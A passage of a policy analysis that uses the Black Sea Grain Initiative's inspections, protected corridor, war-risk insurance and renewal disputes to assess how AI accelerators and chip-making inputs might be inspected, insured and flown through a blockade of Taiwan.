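In February 2023 two Ukrainian ministers accused Russia of demanding documents that the rules did not require and of looking for excuses to halt inspections. They claimed that the delays had kept 10 million tonnes of food from the world in three months (Polityuk, 2023, *Ukraine calls on UN, Turkey to prevent Russia from obstructing grain deal*). That figure looks too high, because the corridor carried 9.4 million tonnes from November to January. Another 10 million would have meant about 6.5 million a month,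 one and a half times its best month.

In April, Russia's foreign ministry made its own accusations. It said that Ukrainian officials were demanding bribes from shipowners, that those who refused waited more than a month for registration, and that Ukraine was holding up inspections of 27 loaded ships, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia accuses Ukraine of sabotaging grain deal with bribery scheme* (2023). Ukrainian officials had an opportunity to take bribes because they chose which applications to send to the JCC, but Russia produced no documents at the time to support the charge. A week before Russia made these accusations, inspections had stopped for a day because the parties could not agree on "operational priorities", according to the United Nations' *Note to Correspondents*.

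By then the main problem was disagreement over which ships to admit. The average inspection took longer in May than in March, 3 hours 27 minutes compared with 2 hours 32 minutes, but the number of inspections fell from 174 to 97. The total time spent inspecting therefore fell from about 441 hours to 335, so the teams had time to inspect more ships in May.

On 25 May the JCC reduced its inspection teams from three to two. It inspected no ships from 1 to 4 June, and on eight days in the first half of June the parties could not agree on new registrations. No ship had been able to go to Pivdennyi since 29 April. Pivdennyi is at the end of the pipeline that Russia wanted Ukraine to reopen for Russian ammonia, so Russia had an obvious motive for keeping ships away from the port. After 27 June the parties approved no new ships at all.

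On 26 May Ukraine counted 54 ships waiting to enter its ports but had submitted applications to the JCC for only 11, according to the United Nations (2023). Ukraine may have seen little point in submitting more while so few were getting through.

Russia probably caused most of the slowdown. It wanted concessions on its own exports, while Ukraine earned money from every ship that sailed. Russia could also slow things down without breaking a deadline, because the JCC's procedures set a time for approving the daily departure list but none for registering or inspecting ships.

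### A cargo list for AI hardware

The grain agreement could describe its cargo in a few words. Ordinary customs codes would work less well for accelerators, because one heading covers almost all integrated circuits and another covers most computers. The list would have to name accelerator and tray models and limit how many each buyer could receive.

A list of AI hardware would have to keep up with new products. The JCC's list included "other foodstuffs" that the JCC authorised, so the parties could add a food without renegotiating the agreement. A similar clause could allow new accelerators to be added, but each party could veto any new model. Negotiators could avoid this by approving successors to the listed models in advance, although China might object if a successor were much faster.

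The list of production inputs would cause more arguments. Chip factories use nitric acid, for example, which is also used to make explosives. It would help if negotiators limited each factory to its average monthly imports before the war and required delivery to that named factory. Taiwan could still divert some of these inputs, but only by cutting chip production.

### What an inspector can learn from a rack

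An inspector who opens a hatch and sees wheat can confirm most of what the grain agreement required. Russians and Ukrainians would both recognize the cargo as wheat, and once people have eaten it, it can't be used for anything else.

A computer rack is harder to inspect than grain. An inspector can count and weigh the trays, but the cooling equipment covers the chips, so the inspector has to trust the label for the chip model. Running the rack would identify the chips more reliably, but it needs liquid cooling and more than 100 kilowatts of power. Inspectors could instead test a single tray on a bench.

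Even a correct label does not identify the final user. Cloud companies rent the same accelerators to many customers, including governments, and an army could become a customer months after delivery. The buyer could also resell the hardware. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). If the charges are true, existing export paperwork failed to prevent the diversion.

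Inspection could also reveal trade secrets. Chinese companies compete with Nvidia, and an inspector who opens a tray sees its circuit board and cooling design. The risk is modest for a product already on sale, since a competitor can buy one and take it apart. It is larger for unreleased models, and larger still for parts of EUV lithography machines, which China cannot legally buy.

Opening the packaging would ruin some of the goods. Dust spoils blank wafers, ordinary light spoils photoresist, and static electricity can destroy memory chips. Grain inspections ran into a somewhat similar problem on 1 November 2022, when inspectors broke off their work on two ships because of fumigated cargo.

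Delay can do as much damage as handling. In January 2023 grain ships waited an average of 21 days between application and inspection. A similar wait would use up almost half of the 45 days that suppliers have to deliver liquid helium.

Several checks could take the place of opening every crate:

| Check | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing at the factory | The crate still holds what a witness saw packed | Who uses the hardware after delivery |
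| Register of serial numbers | Which unit went to which buyer | Whether the buyer still has it |
| Chip location check | Roughly where a working chip is | Its use, and the location of chips that are offline |
| Advance certificate | The blockading state has approved the shipment and the buyer | Whether the crate matches the paperwork |

### Seals and serial numbers

Neutral witnesses could watch workers pack each crate, then record the serial numbers and fix a numbered seal that breaks if anyone opens the crate. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses such seals on stored nuclear material. Airport inspectors would then have to check only the seal and its number. Wafers and photoresist coming into Taiwan could travel the same way, with witnesses at the suppliers' factories in Japan.

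The witnesses would work in the packing hall, where they could learn far less about how TSMC makes chips than they could on the production line. Both China and Taiwan would have to trust them. China might also insist on sending its own inspectors, and Taiwan could refuse to have them on the island during a war. The grain agreement solved this problem by having ships inspected in Türkiye. Chinese inspectors could similarly open a few crates at a stopover in a neutral country.

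Inspectors would not need to open many racks. If they chose five of the 55 racks on a full freighter at random, they would have a 9 per cent chance of finding a single bad rack and a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. Someone who hid one bad rack on every flight would have an 85 per cent chance of being caught within 20 flights, or about five days at the rate estimated for Nvidia's sales. Random checks would therefore probably catch regular smuggling but miss a single smuggled rack. A state that feared one particular item, such as a missile guidance unit, would want to scan every crate. Airports already X-ray cargo, but a filled rack may be too dense for a clear picture.

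A register of serial numbers would be easy to run, because a database can easily handle Nvidia's estimated sales of about 17,000 accelerators a day. Labels are easy to swap, so the register should also use the secret key that recent Nvidia data-centre accelerators contain. Nvidia can confirm a chip's identity by checking its reply to a digital challenge. The chip has to be running, so this would work for a sample on a test bench, or after delivery, but not for chips in a sealed crate.

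The register would show how many accelerators each AI company was receiving, which is a commercial secret. China would want that information even if it had no interest in the inspections. A neutral office could keep the full register and tell China only whether a given shipment matched it.

### Checking where chips are

Once the chips are running, their response times can help to show where they are. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a five-millisecond round trip means the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem much closer. The chip must sign the reply with its own key, or another machine could answer in its place.

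American interest in such checks comes from fear that chips will be smuggled to China. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it announced larger export-control and national-security programmes, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Huang had resigned earlier in the autumn, and the company had just reinstated him.

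US law did not require location checks as of mid-November 2026. The November rule on foreign data centres deals with customers' ownership. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further, but it was still a bill, and by November 2026 members of Congress were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

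*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The department could choose location signals or only periodic visits to data centres. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that an owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could move chips into place before they arrived. The quoted text supports this, because it does not require random or short-notice visits.

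Industry has given mixed accounts of whether location checks are practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the claim, but the timing method relies on known physics, and Fleet Intelligence suggests that Nvidia already has some of the software.

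The bill would do little for an agreement with China. It covers chips sent to foreign countries, but the largest buyers of Taiwanese accelerators are American companies with many of their data centres in the United States. It is also meant to show that chips have not reached China, while China would want to know whether they were helping the American armed forces. A chip's reply from Texas would not show this, and a military data centre would probably be disconnected from the internet, so its chips could not reply.

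A missed reply would not prove diversion either, because war damages cables and power lines, and the owner may have switched the chip off. The JCC had the same trouble with AIS and treated a lost signal as a reason to contact the captain. An agreement on AI hardware could use missed replies to decide which data centres inspectors should visit.

Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, which could stop diverted chips from working. But China would want a say in withdrawing licences, and no American government would let an enemy switch off data centres in the United States.

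No check described here would show China what an accelerator in an American data centre is computing. Inspectors would have to examine the programs and data of the company's customers, and neither the company nor the customers would permit it. China would have to accept a promise about how the accelerators would be used, backed by a list of civilian buyers. Its own export controls already distinguish between civilian and military buyers in a similar way.

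### Certificates in advance

Britain had to sort harmless cargo from contraband on a much larger scale in both world wars. Searching every neutral ship at sea was slow and dangerous, so in March 1916 Britain began to issue navicerts, short for navigation certificates. An exporter described the goods and the buyer to a British consulate before shipping. If British officials did not object, they issued a certificate that travelled with the goods and helped them past the naval patrols. A ship whose whole cargo had certificates faced little delay.

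The idea had come from the American consul general in London, who wanted to spare American exporters the searches. By April 1917 Britain had granted about 30,000 of 40,000 applications. It revived the system in December 1939 and was handling 5,000 to 7,000 applications a month in 1941. Nvidia's racks would need only about 130 flights a month, so paperwork alone should not be an obstacle.

Certificates helped exporters, who learned of a refusal before the goods left. They also saved Britain's navy work and let Britain ration neutral countries' imports. Officials could refuse further certificates once a country had imported as much as it normally used, which left little to resell to Germany. The same method would enforce the quantity limits on production inputs going into Taiwan.

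The system became compulsory in July 1940. According to Hansard (1940), the record of British parliamentary debates, the shipping minister also offered "ship's warrants" to neutral owners who promised not to help the enemy. A ship with a warrant could use British-controlled fuel, repair yards and insurance without the separate inquiry that other ships faced each time they asked for them. A British official said in *Navicerts System* (1941), a newspaper report, that by January 1941 four-fifths of the shipping tonnage outside enemy countries was under British control or in the warrant scheme. China could put similar pressure on cargo airlines, many of which depend on flights to Chinese cities.

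The United States, then neutral, disliked the revived system. *Memorandum of Conversation* records the complaints that Berle, an assistant secretary of state, made to the British ambassador in early 1940. He said Britain had imposed the system without agreeing the terms and was treating American cargo as contraband until someone proved otherwise. It had held one ship for fifteen days and found nothing. It had also refused a certificate to one American exporter while granting them to others who were shipping to the same country. Berle suspected that officials were basing their decisions on who the seller was, and he wanted an assurance that there would be no blacklist.

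China could abuse certificates for accelerators in the same way. It could approve shipments to one American AI company and refuse them to a competitor, or use the applications to study both. An agreement could prevent some of this by naming the approved buyers and having a neutral office issue the certificates. China could then object to a buyer when the parties wrote the list, but not each time a plane was ready to leave.

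The law of war already allows certificates of this kind for aircraft, but a certificate does not prove what is in the crate. Britain could rely on certificates because its patrols could still stop a ship and check the cargo against them. For accelerators, the factory seal and the random checks would verify the contents. The UN's 2026 plan for the Strait of Hormuz makes inspection optional, but a state blockading Taiwan would be unlikely to let goods in on paperwork alone.

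Each step would also need a deadline, which the JCC lacked for registration and inspection. Two days might be enough to object to a certificate, and six hours to inspect a loaded aircraft. If the inspectors missed the deadline, the neutral members of the team could finish the work alone, as UN and Turkish inspectors did on 1 November 2022. China could still stop the plane by force, but it would have to break the agreement openly, whereas Russia could delay grain ships for months and say its inspectors were being careful.

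## Protecting the route and insuring the carriers

A ship that had passed inspection near Istanbul still had to cross a war zone to reach Odesa. Ukraine and Russia agreed on a route, promised not to attack ships using it, and told their forces when each ship would pass, but they provided no armed escort. Few shipowners would sail unless insurers trusted these arrangements.

### The corridor

The Joint Coordination Centre's procedures set out a protected corridor 111 nautical miles long and 3 wide (about 206 by 5.6 kilometres), running from the open sea off Romania to the edge of Ukraine's territorial waters. Northbound ships kept to the eastern side and southbound ships to the western. At the northern end, ships joined convoys, took on Ukrainian pilots and followed channels no more than 200 metres wide to the ports.

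No warship, military aircraft or drone could come within 10 nautical miles of a merchant ship in the corridor. This buffer zone moved with the ship but did not extend into Ukraine's territorial waters, where Ukrainian forces were defending the coast.

Ships had to be easy to recognise. They transmitted their position continuously by AIS, displayed the signals of a vessel that cannot easily manoeuvre, and lit their decks at night or in poor visibility. They were supposed to cross between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m., when crews could best see drifting mines and military forces were least likely to mistake a grain ship for something else. Crossing the corridor at 12 knots took a little over nine hours, so a ship could do it in one day.

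The JCC sent each ship's movements to the Russian, Ukrainian and Turkish delegations, which passed them to their armed forces. If the forces had no objection, each delegation confirmed that all its units in the area knew about the ship and that the ship could move safely. If a delegation warned of a threat, such as fighting nearby, the JCC could act to protect the ship.

The parties also offered "maximum assurances" of safety in the UN text, but they set no penalty for an attack. A naval escort would have broken the buffer rule, and Türkiye had already asked outside navies to stay away.

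### The strike on Odesa

On 23 July 2022, the day after the signing, two Russian Kalibr cruise missiles hit the port of Odesa and Ukraine shot down two more, according to WHYY's *Russia hits Ukraine's Black Sea port despite grain deal*. The regional governor reported injuries, but a Ukrainian military spokeswoman said the missiles hit no grain stores. Port Technology's *Russia strikes Ukrainian Port of Odesa hours after signing grain deal* reports that Russia claimed to have destroyed a warship and missiles at a shipyard in the port.

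If that was true, Russia could argue that the shipyard was not part of the agreement, which named three ports but did not list the protected buildings.

The strike added to nervousness in the market. The Maritime Executive noted that war-risk cover for a voyage to Odesa had already been uncertain. David Laborde, a researcher quoted in IFPRI's *Russia attacks Odesa port a day after signing grain deal, Ukraine says* (2022), expected ship operators to wait for many quiet days before sailing, but did not think the agreement was over. Ukraine kept preparing its ports, and the first ship left nine days after the strike.

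The owners of the first ships had a special reason to let them sail, because the ships had been stuck in Ukraine since February with more than 500,000 tonnes of grain on board, according to S&P Global (2022). Three of them left on 5 August with maize for Ireland, Türkiye and Britain. Getting other owners to send ships in was harder. By that date the JCC had authorised one inbound ship, the *Fulmar S*, which was waiting for inspection.

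Many leading shipowners were still avoiding the corridor in September. Lloyd's List's *Ukraine grain exports reliant on small old blacklisted ships* found that the average ship there was 20 years old and 30 per cent of ships flew flags with poor safety records.

### How war-risk insurance works

War-risk insurance is separate cover for loss through acts of war, which ordinary policies exclude. For a voyage to Odesa it worked in five steps:

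1. The shipowner already had annual policies for damage to the ship, for liability to other people, and for war.
2. The Joint War Committee, a group of London insurers, had listed the Black Sea as high-risk, so the owner had to arrange extra cover before entering.
3. An insurer quoted an additional premium as a percentage of the ship's value, usually for seven days.
4. The grain's owner bought separate war cover for the cargo.
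5. If the ship stayed in listed waters for more than seven days, the shipowner had to pay again.

Banks usually required insurance on both the ship and its cargo (Cohn and Saul, 2022), so an owner willing to go without insurance often could not.

In August 2022, one insurance source expected to charge about 3 per cent of a ship's value for a voyage through the corridor (Saul and Cohn, 2022, *Insurers Ready Ukrainian Grain Coverage As First Ship Sails*). An older ship was worth around $20 million (Insurance Journal, 2023), so the premium would be $600,000, or about $18 a tonne on an average cargo of 33,000 tonnes.

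The table applies the same calculation to other rates. The pre-war rate comes from *Lloyd's Insurer Ascot, Marsh Provide Coverage for Grain Ship Sailing From Ukraine* (Hussain, 2022), the April rate from Fortune (2022), and the September rate from Lloyd's List.

| Date | Rate for the voyage | Premium on a $20 million ship | Per tonne of grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 0.025% | $5,000 | $0.15 |
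| April 2022, before the agreement | Up to 10% | $2,000,000 | $61 |
| Early August 2022 | About 3% | $600,000 | $18 |
| September 2022 | About 0.5% | $100,000 | $3 |

Reported rates for August ranged from 2 to 5 per cent, and S&P Global's shipping sources expected ship cover to cost $12 to $32 a tonne on a larger vessel. Even $32 was far less than the $150 or more it cost to export grain through foreign ports. But cover for a newer ship worth $40 million would have cost twice as much for the same cargo, which helps explain why exporters used old ships.

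Insurance rates fell to 0.5 per cent after two months without an incident in the corridor. Fast inspections also helped, because ships could finish the trip within the seven days their insurance covered.

### The Ascot and Marsh facility

Before the agreement, insurers would cover grain from Ukraine's Black Sea ports only with naval escorts and a plan for the mines, according to Hussain. The corridor offered no escorts, but on 29 July 2022 Ascot (2022), an insurer at Lloyd's of London, announced a facility, arranged by the broker Marsh, that would cover each cargo for up to $50 million. Lloyd's is a market in which groups of insurers share large risks.

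The facility insured the grain, while shipowners bought their own cover for the ships. An average cargo was worth about $10 million, so the coverage limit was generous. Marsh did not disclose the price of the grain cover but promised a partial refund for each safe voyage. According to *Sharing risk to move grain during the Ukrainian crisis*, from Lloyd's, a simplified buying process let customers get cover in weeks instead of months.

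Insurers reacted quickly to political events. On 31 October 2022, two days after Russia suspended its participation, Ascot stopped quoting for new shipments. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Insurer Ascot Pauses Writing New Cover for Ukrainian Grain Shipments* (2022) reports that existing policies remained in force and that quotes from the previous week were still valid for seven days. Twelve ships left Ukraine that day with 354,500 tonnes, the corridor's highest daily total to that point. Ascot was quoting again by 3 November, according to The Insurer's *Ascot resumes Ukraine grain facility as Russia rejoins grain export deal* (2022). A longer suspension would have stopped most of the traffic once the old quotes expired, even without a Russian attack.

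Insurers normally limit their losses by buying insurance of their own, called reinsurance. In January 2023 reinsurers began to exclude ships and aircraft in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus, and war premiums for ships rose by 20 to 25 per cent. The grain facility did not raise its rates, because its 21 insurers shared the risk among themselves and did not need reinsurance.

Short renewals of the agreement also caused a problem for insurers. After Russia accepted only 60 more days in March 2023, the chairman of Lloyd's, Bruce Carnegie-Brown, said that less than 30 days' notice of an extension would become "a bit problematic". Saul (2023) also reports in *Insurers Continue to Cover Ukraine Grain Corridor Shipments, for Now* that up to 60 ships had been trapped in Ukraine since the start of the war. Their owners could claim a total loss after a year, and insurers faced claims of at least half a billion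 dollars for ships that might be undamaged.

### Cover without a Russian promise

When the agreement ended in July 2023, Russia told the IMO that it was withdrawing its safety guarantees. Insurers had to reassess the risk, and one source told Insurance Journal that cover would stop altogether if Russia mined the area (*Insurers Reviewing Black Sea Ship Cover After Russia Quits Grain Deal*, 2023).

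In February 2023 Ukraine's parliament set aside up to 20 billion hryvnias, about $540 million, to compensate shipowners for war damage, and the government approved the details in June. According to Shipping Telegraph, an owner could claim only after an insurer had refused in writing to pay. Owners would therefore have had to risk their ships before knowing who would pay for any damage.

The next scheme, called Unity, made ordinary insurance cheaper. Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, launched it that November with Lloyd's insurers and the Ukrainian government (Marsh McLennan, 2023). It covered each voyage for up to $50 million of damage to the ship and another $50 million of liability to others. Two Ukrainian state banks provided letters of credit, which are promises to pay, and Germany's DZ Bank backed them. If a ship was hit, the insurers would pay the owner, recover the first part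 of the loss through the letters of credit, and bear only the rest themselves.

Unity began just after a Russian missile hit the *Kmax Ruler*, a cargo ship in a Ukrainian port. The Maritime Executive's *UK PM Sunak Assists Ukraine with Deal for War Risk Insurance* (2023) reports that the war-risk insurance rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent of a ship's value, although ships kept coming. Marsh later said rates had fallen by more than half since Unity began, according to The Insurer's *Unity facility has led to 50% rate reductions with more to follow*. Marsh was promoting its own scheme, and rates would probably have dropped somewhat anyway as the shock of the strike wore off.

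In March 2024 the Unity insurance facility expanded to cover ships carrying any non-military cargo, including electrical equipment and containers (Marsh McLennan, *Unity insurance facility expanded to cover all shipping*, 2024). Governments could therefore use a similar scheme for ships carrying AI hardware, but they would also need to insure the hardware itself, because Unity did not insure cargo.

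Events in 2026 show the limits of insurance. gCaptain's *London's Marine Insurers Widen Black Sea High Risk Zone* (2026) reports that in September, after attacks on dozens of ships, the Joint War Committee extended its high-risk listing to the whole Black Sea, apart from neighbouring countries' territorial waters. In three weeks of October, attackers hit at least eight cargo ships off Romania and Bulgaria, and about 34 sailors died or went missing, according to MarineLink's *Black Sea Shipping Faces Insurance Squeeze as Constanta Port Stays Resilient* (2026). Owners could still buy insurance, but it cost about $2.5 million a voyage, or $35.70 a tonne, according to a Ukrainian grain exchange cited in BlackSeaNews' *Страхування рейсу до чорноморських портів подорожчало до $2,5 млн*. Ukraine's wheat exports in the first 16 days of October were 36 per cent lower than a year earlier. The attacks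 themselves, and queues on other routes, probably reduced exports as much as the premiums did.

### Insuring a planeload of accelerators

A cargo plane full of GB300 racks would carry about $275 million of hardware, more than five times the Ascot facility's limit. A planeload of Vera Rubin racks or unpacked trays would be worth even more.

Airlines could stay within a $50 million limit by loading only ten GB300 racks on each aircraft. They would then need about 24 flights a day, instead of four or five, to move Nvidia's estimated quarterly sales. A higher limit makes more sense, because every extra flight would be another chance for a mistake. Insurers already cover tankers and gas carriers worth up to $250 million, so the market could insure one planeload, but it might not be able to cover several losses. Ukraine's $540 million compensation fund would not quite have paid for two planeloads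 of GB300 racks.

Paying the premium would be easier than raising the limit. At 3 per cent, cover for a $5 million rack would cost $150,000, roughly what the rack loses in value in one to one and a half months. A buyer who expected to wait longer than that would do better to pay the premium.

Insurers may not offer aircraft the rates they offered grain ships. A premium of 0.5 per cent can pay for one total loss in every 200 trips. At that loss rate, 390 flights a quarter would mean about two lost freighters, and airlines and crews would stop flying well before losses got that high. The flights would continue only if the danger were much smaller than a 0.5 per cent premium implies, in which case cover could be fairly cheap. Otherwise, insurers would probably refuse to quote.

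A war over Taiwan could also leave airlines without war cover. Insurers can normally cancel it at seven days' notice. Standard London aviation policies end automatically if war breaks out between any two of Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China, and standard war policies for ships have a similar clause. The war in Ukraine did not trigger these clauses, but a war between China and the United States would. Around 90 per cent of marine and aviation war insurance comes from London, so airlines would have few other places to buy cover.

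Standard war cover for air cargo generally applies only while the goods are on the aircraft. Racks waiting in an airport warehouse for inspection would need a special policy. Storing four planeloads in one building would expose more than $1 billion of hardware to a single missile.

Insurers would also worry that China might order an aircraft to land for inspection and then keep it. Russia kept hundreds of leased airliners after the 2022 invasion, and in June 2025 London's High Court ruled that the lessors' war-risk insurers had to pay for many of them.

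Governments would therefore have to carry much of the risk, and Ukraine tried this for aircraft too. According to the Ministry for Restoration's *Ukraine will compensate for possible losses for civilian vessels* (2023), in February 2022 the government set aside 16.6 billion hryvnias, then about $590 million, to support airlines, lessors and insurers and keep flights going as insurers withdrew. Less than two weeks later, Russia invaded and Ukraine closed its airspace, so the guarantee could not keep flights going.

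### Mistaken identity in the air

Armed forces have repeatedly shot at airliners that they took for military targets:

| Flight | Year | Who fired | Probably mistaken for | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 1988 | An American warship | An Iranian fighter | 290 |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 | 2014 | Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine | A Ukrainian military aircraft | 298 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752 | 2020 | Iranian air defences | A cruise missile | 176 |
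| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | 2024 | Russian air defences | A Ukrainian drone | 38 |

All four were scheduled flights. The 2020 case is the most worrying for an air corridor, because Iran's military had cleared the flight to leave Tehran. According to Iran's investigators, a missile crew's misaligned radar made the aircraft appear to be approaching the city. The crew could not reach its command post and fired without permission, about three minutes after take-off. The JCC's notices would not have prevented this, because they depended on the information reaching every unit.

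A coastal battery's crew has much longer to identify a ship than an air defense crew has to identify an aircraft. A ship moving at 12 knots takes 50 minutes to travel 10 nautical miles, the radius of the JCC's buffer zone, while a cargo jet flying at 480 knots takes 75 seconds. A patrol boat can stop a suspicious ship and send people aboard, but a fighter can only follow an aircraft and signal to it. A cargo jet may also look much like a bomber or a military transport on radar.

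A mistake is also more likely to destroy an aircraft than a ship. The *Kmax Ruler* stayed afloat after the missile hit it, but a hit that damages only part of a ship can bring down a jet. A cargo plane has only a few crew, so fewer people would die than on an airliner, and perhaps fewer than on a sunken ship. However, the entire cargo would be lost, and other airlines would probably stop flying until they knew who had fired and why.

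### What an air corridor would need

An air route would first require reopening the airspace. Ukraine's airspace stayed closed to airlines throughout the grain agreement, even while ships sailed from Odesa. Negotiators would need to define a lane by position, altitude and time, and both sides' forces would have to accept it. A 10-mile buffer would be too small for jets. The lane would also need room for an aircraft to turn back or divert, and ground-based navigation beacons in case the armed forces jammed satellite signals.

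Short time windows would be safer than a lane that is always open. Five freighters taking off 15 minutes apart would all be in the air within an hour, so both sides could ban firing into the lane for a couple of hours a day, unless a senior officer confirmed a threat. The ban would have to apply to the defender's missile crews as well as the attacker's. Either side could send drones or aircraft through the lane behind the freighters, so each would want to monitor it with its own radar.

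The lane would need an airport with a usable runway, fuel, power, air traffic controllers and machines to load heavy crates. The promise not to attack would have to cover all of these. Given the Odesa strike, negotiators should mark the protected buildings on a map and keep weapons and military aircraft away from them. Keeping them away could be a large concession for a defender short of runways.

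Every state able to attack the airport would also have to make the promise. During Yemen's civil war, the UN flew staff and aid to Sanaa with clearance from the Saudi-led coalition that controlled the airspace. Israel was not part of that arrangement, and in December 2024 it bombed the airport while the head of the World Health Organization was waiting to leave, injuring a member of his plane's crew.

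Foreign cargo planes stranded at the start of a blockade could make the first flights, as the trapped grain ships made the first voyages. Their owners would already want them out, and a few safe departures with cheap cargo would give insurers some evidence that the route was safe before anyone loaded $275 million of accelerators.

If the two sides could not make the airspace safe enough, ships could carry the racks to a neutral port a day or two away, where aircraft could collect them. That delay would be short compared with three weeks at sea. But one week's racks would be worth about $8 billion, so shippers would have to divide them among many small ships to keep each load insurable.

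## Renewal, suspension and collapse

Airlines and insurers can rely on a protected route only as long as the guarantee behind it lasts. Ukraine and Russia never guaranteed the grain corridor for more than 120 days at a time, and Russia suspended its participation 99 days after signing.

### The renewal clause

The UN text let the 120-day agreement "be extended automatically for the same period" unless a party objected. The clause set no notice period, so a party could object on the last day. It also left open what would happen if one party proposed a change and the others refused it.

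| Deadline | Outcome | Date of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2022 | 120 more days | 17 November |
| 18 March 2023 | 60 more days according to Russia, 120 according to Ukraine | 18 March |
| 18 May 2023 | 60 more days | 17 May |
| 17 July 2023 | No renewal | 17 July |

In October 2022 Russian diplomats said a renewal would have to do more for Russia's own grain and fertiliser exports. Russia nevertheless accepted the first extension without any changes, according to *Black Sea grain deal extended for four months, Ukraine and Russia say* (Mostafa, 2022).

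In March 2023 Russia offered to extend the agreement by only 60 days. Ukraine objected that the agreement provided for 120. The UN and Türkiye announced an extension on the day of the deadline without saying how long it was. The text favoured Ukraine, since "the same period" can only mean 120 days, but Russia could reply that it was proposing a change, as the renewal clause allowed. Russia's count mattered more in practice because the ships needed its promise not to attack. The UN reported further talks in Istanbul on 11 May, and a second 60-day term followed. The parties never had to settle the question, because that term ended on 17 July, the day Ukraine's 120 days would also have run out.

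The shorter terms were a warning that the initiative might collapse. From March, Russia had a chance to threaten withdrawal every two months instead of every four, and shipowners learned of each renewal at most a day or two before the deadline. The JCC was also admitting fewer ships each month.

### The suspension of October 2022

Early on 29 October 2022, Ukrainian aerial and naval drones attacked Russian warships at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, the main base of the Black Sea Fleet. Russia accused Ukraine of using the humanitarian corridor as cover, according to news.am. The Russian defence ministry suggested that one drone might have been launched from a ship chartered to carry grain.

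The UN answered that no cargo ship had been in the corridor that night. The UN (2022) reported that nine ships crossed on 29 October, but ships normally crossed by day. The UN's answer is strong evidence against a launch from a grain ship in the corridor. Naval drones could still have travelled along the empty lane, which would have broken the rule keeping military craft away. The attack on the warships was not itself a breach, because the agreement protected only the participating merchant ships and port facilities.

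On 29 October Russia's delegation in Istanbul told the UN coordinator, Amir Abdulla, that it was worried about the ships' safety, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. On 30 October the delegation told the JCC that the suspension was indefinite and covered inspections. It offered to keep talking to the UN and Türkiye and to deal with urgent decisions remotely, according to the UN (2022).

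The other delegations let ships sail despite Russia's suspension. They approved 14 for 31 October, 12 of them outbound, according to Interfax's *Russia ready for remote cooperation with Turkey, UN on grain deal*. On 1 November they sent three more with 84,490 tonnes of food and informed the Russian delegation, the United Nations reported. Martin Griffiths told the Security Council that the agreement's commitments "remain in force" and that Russia had only suspended its activities, according to MIA's *Transports continue despite Russian suspension of grain deal* (2022). If he was right, Russia was still bound by its promise not to attack, and it did not attack the ships.

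It is not known how long the sailings could have continued. The United Nations called them "a temporary and extraordinary measure", and the delegations planned none for 2 November. By then 17 ships had sailed in two days, according to Ukrainian figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Turkey, UN to put ‘grain corridor’ on hold on Nov. 2* (2022). Insurers had already stopped quoting for new voyages.

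Putin told Erdoğan by telephone that he wanted an investigation of the attack and a guarantee that Ukraine would not use the corridor for military purposes. Russia returned on 2 November, saying Ukraine had given the guarantee in writing. Ukraine said it had promised nothing new, because it had never used the corridor that way and did not intend to. Both accounts could be accurate if Ukraine restated its existing obligations.

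Russia gained very little from the suspension. It may have rejoined the initiative because the alternatives were worse. Ships were leaving without Russian inspectors on board, and to stop them Russia would have had to attack vessels that Türkiye had helped to clear.

### The end in July 2023

Two of Russia's five demands dominated the final weeks: reconnecting Rosselkhozbank, the Russian Agricultural Bank, to SWIFT and reopening the ammonia pipeline. The pipeline runs about 2,500 kilometres from Tolyatti in Russia to the Odesa region and had been idle since the invasion. An explosion damaged it on 5 June 2023, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. After that, Ukraine probably could not have reopened it by mid-July, even if it had wanted to.

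The European Union had cut the bank off from SWIFT. In July Guterres wrote to Putin proposing a compromise: a subsidiary of the bank would regain access, and Russia would extend the agreement for several months. Russia insisted on access for the bank itself. On 17 July the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the agreement was over and that Russia would return once others had carried out the part concerning Russian exports. Naval drones had struck the bridge to Crimea that morning. Peskov denied any connection, which is plausible, since Russia had been threatening to leave for weeks.

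Russia blamed the UN and Western governments for not keeping their commitments. Ukraine and its allies accused Russia of blackmailing countries that needed food. Russia was right that the Russian Agricultural Bank was still outside SWIFT and the ammonia pipeline to Odesa was still closed. But the UN had only promised to try to secure these concessions, and Russia's grain exports had reached a record without either.

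Russia's behaviour after 17 July also makes its explanation harder to believe. The next day it began bombing grain terminals around Odesa, destroying equipment that a renewed agreement would have needed. Russia probably left because the agreement by then benefited Ukraine more than Russia, and its unmet demands gave it a reason that some importing countries would accept. The renewal clause allowed Russia to leave, so no one could punish it for a breach.

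### Ukraine opens its own route

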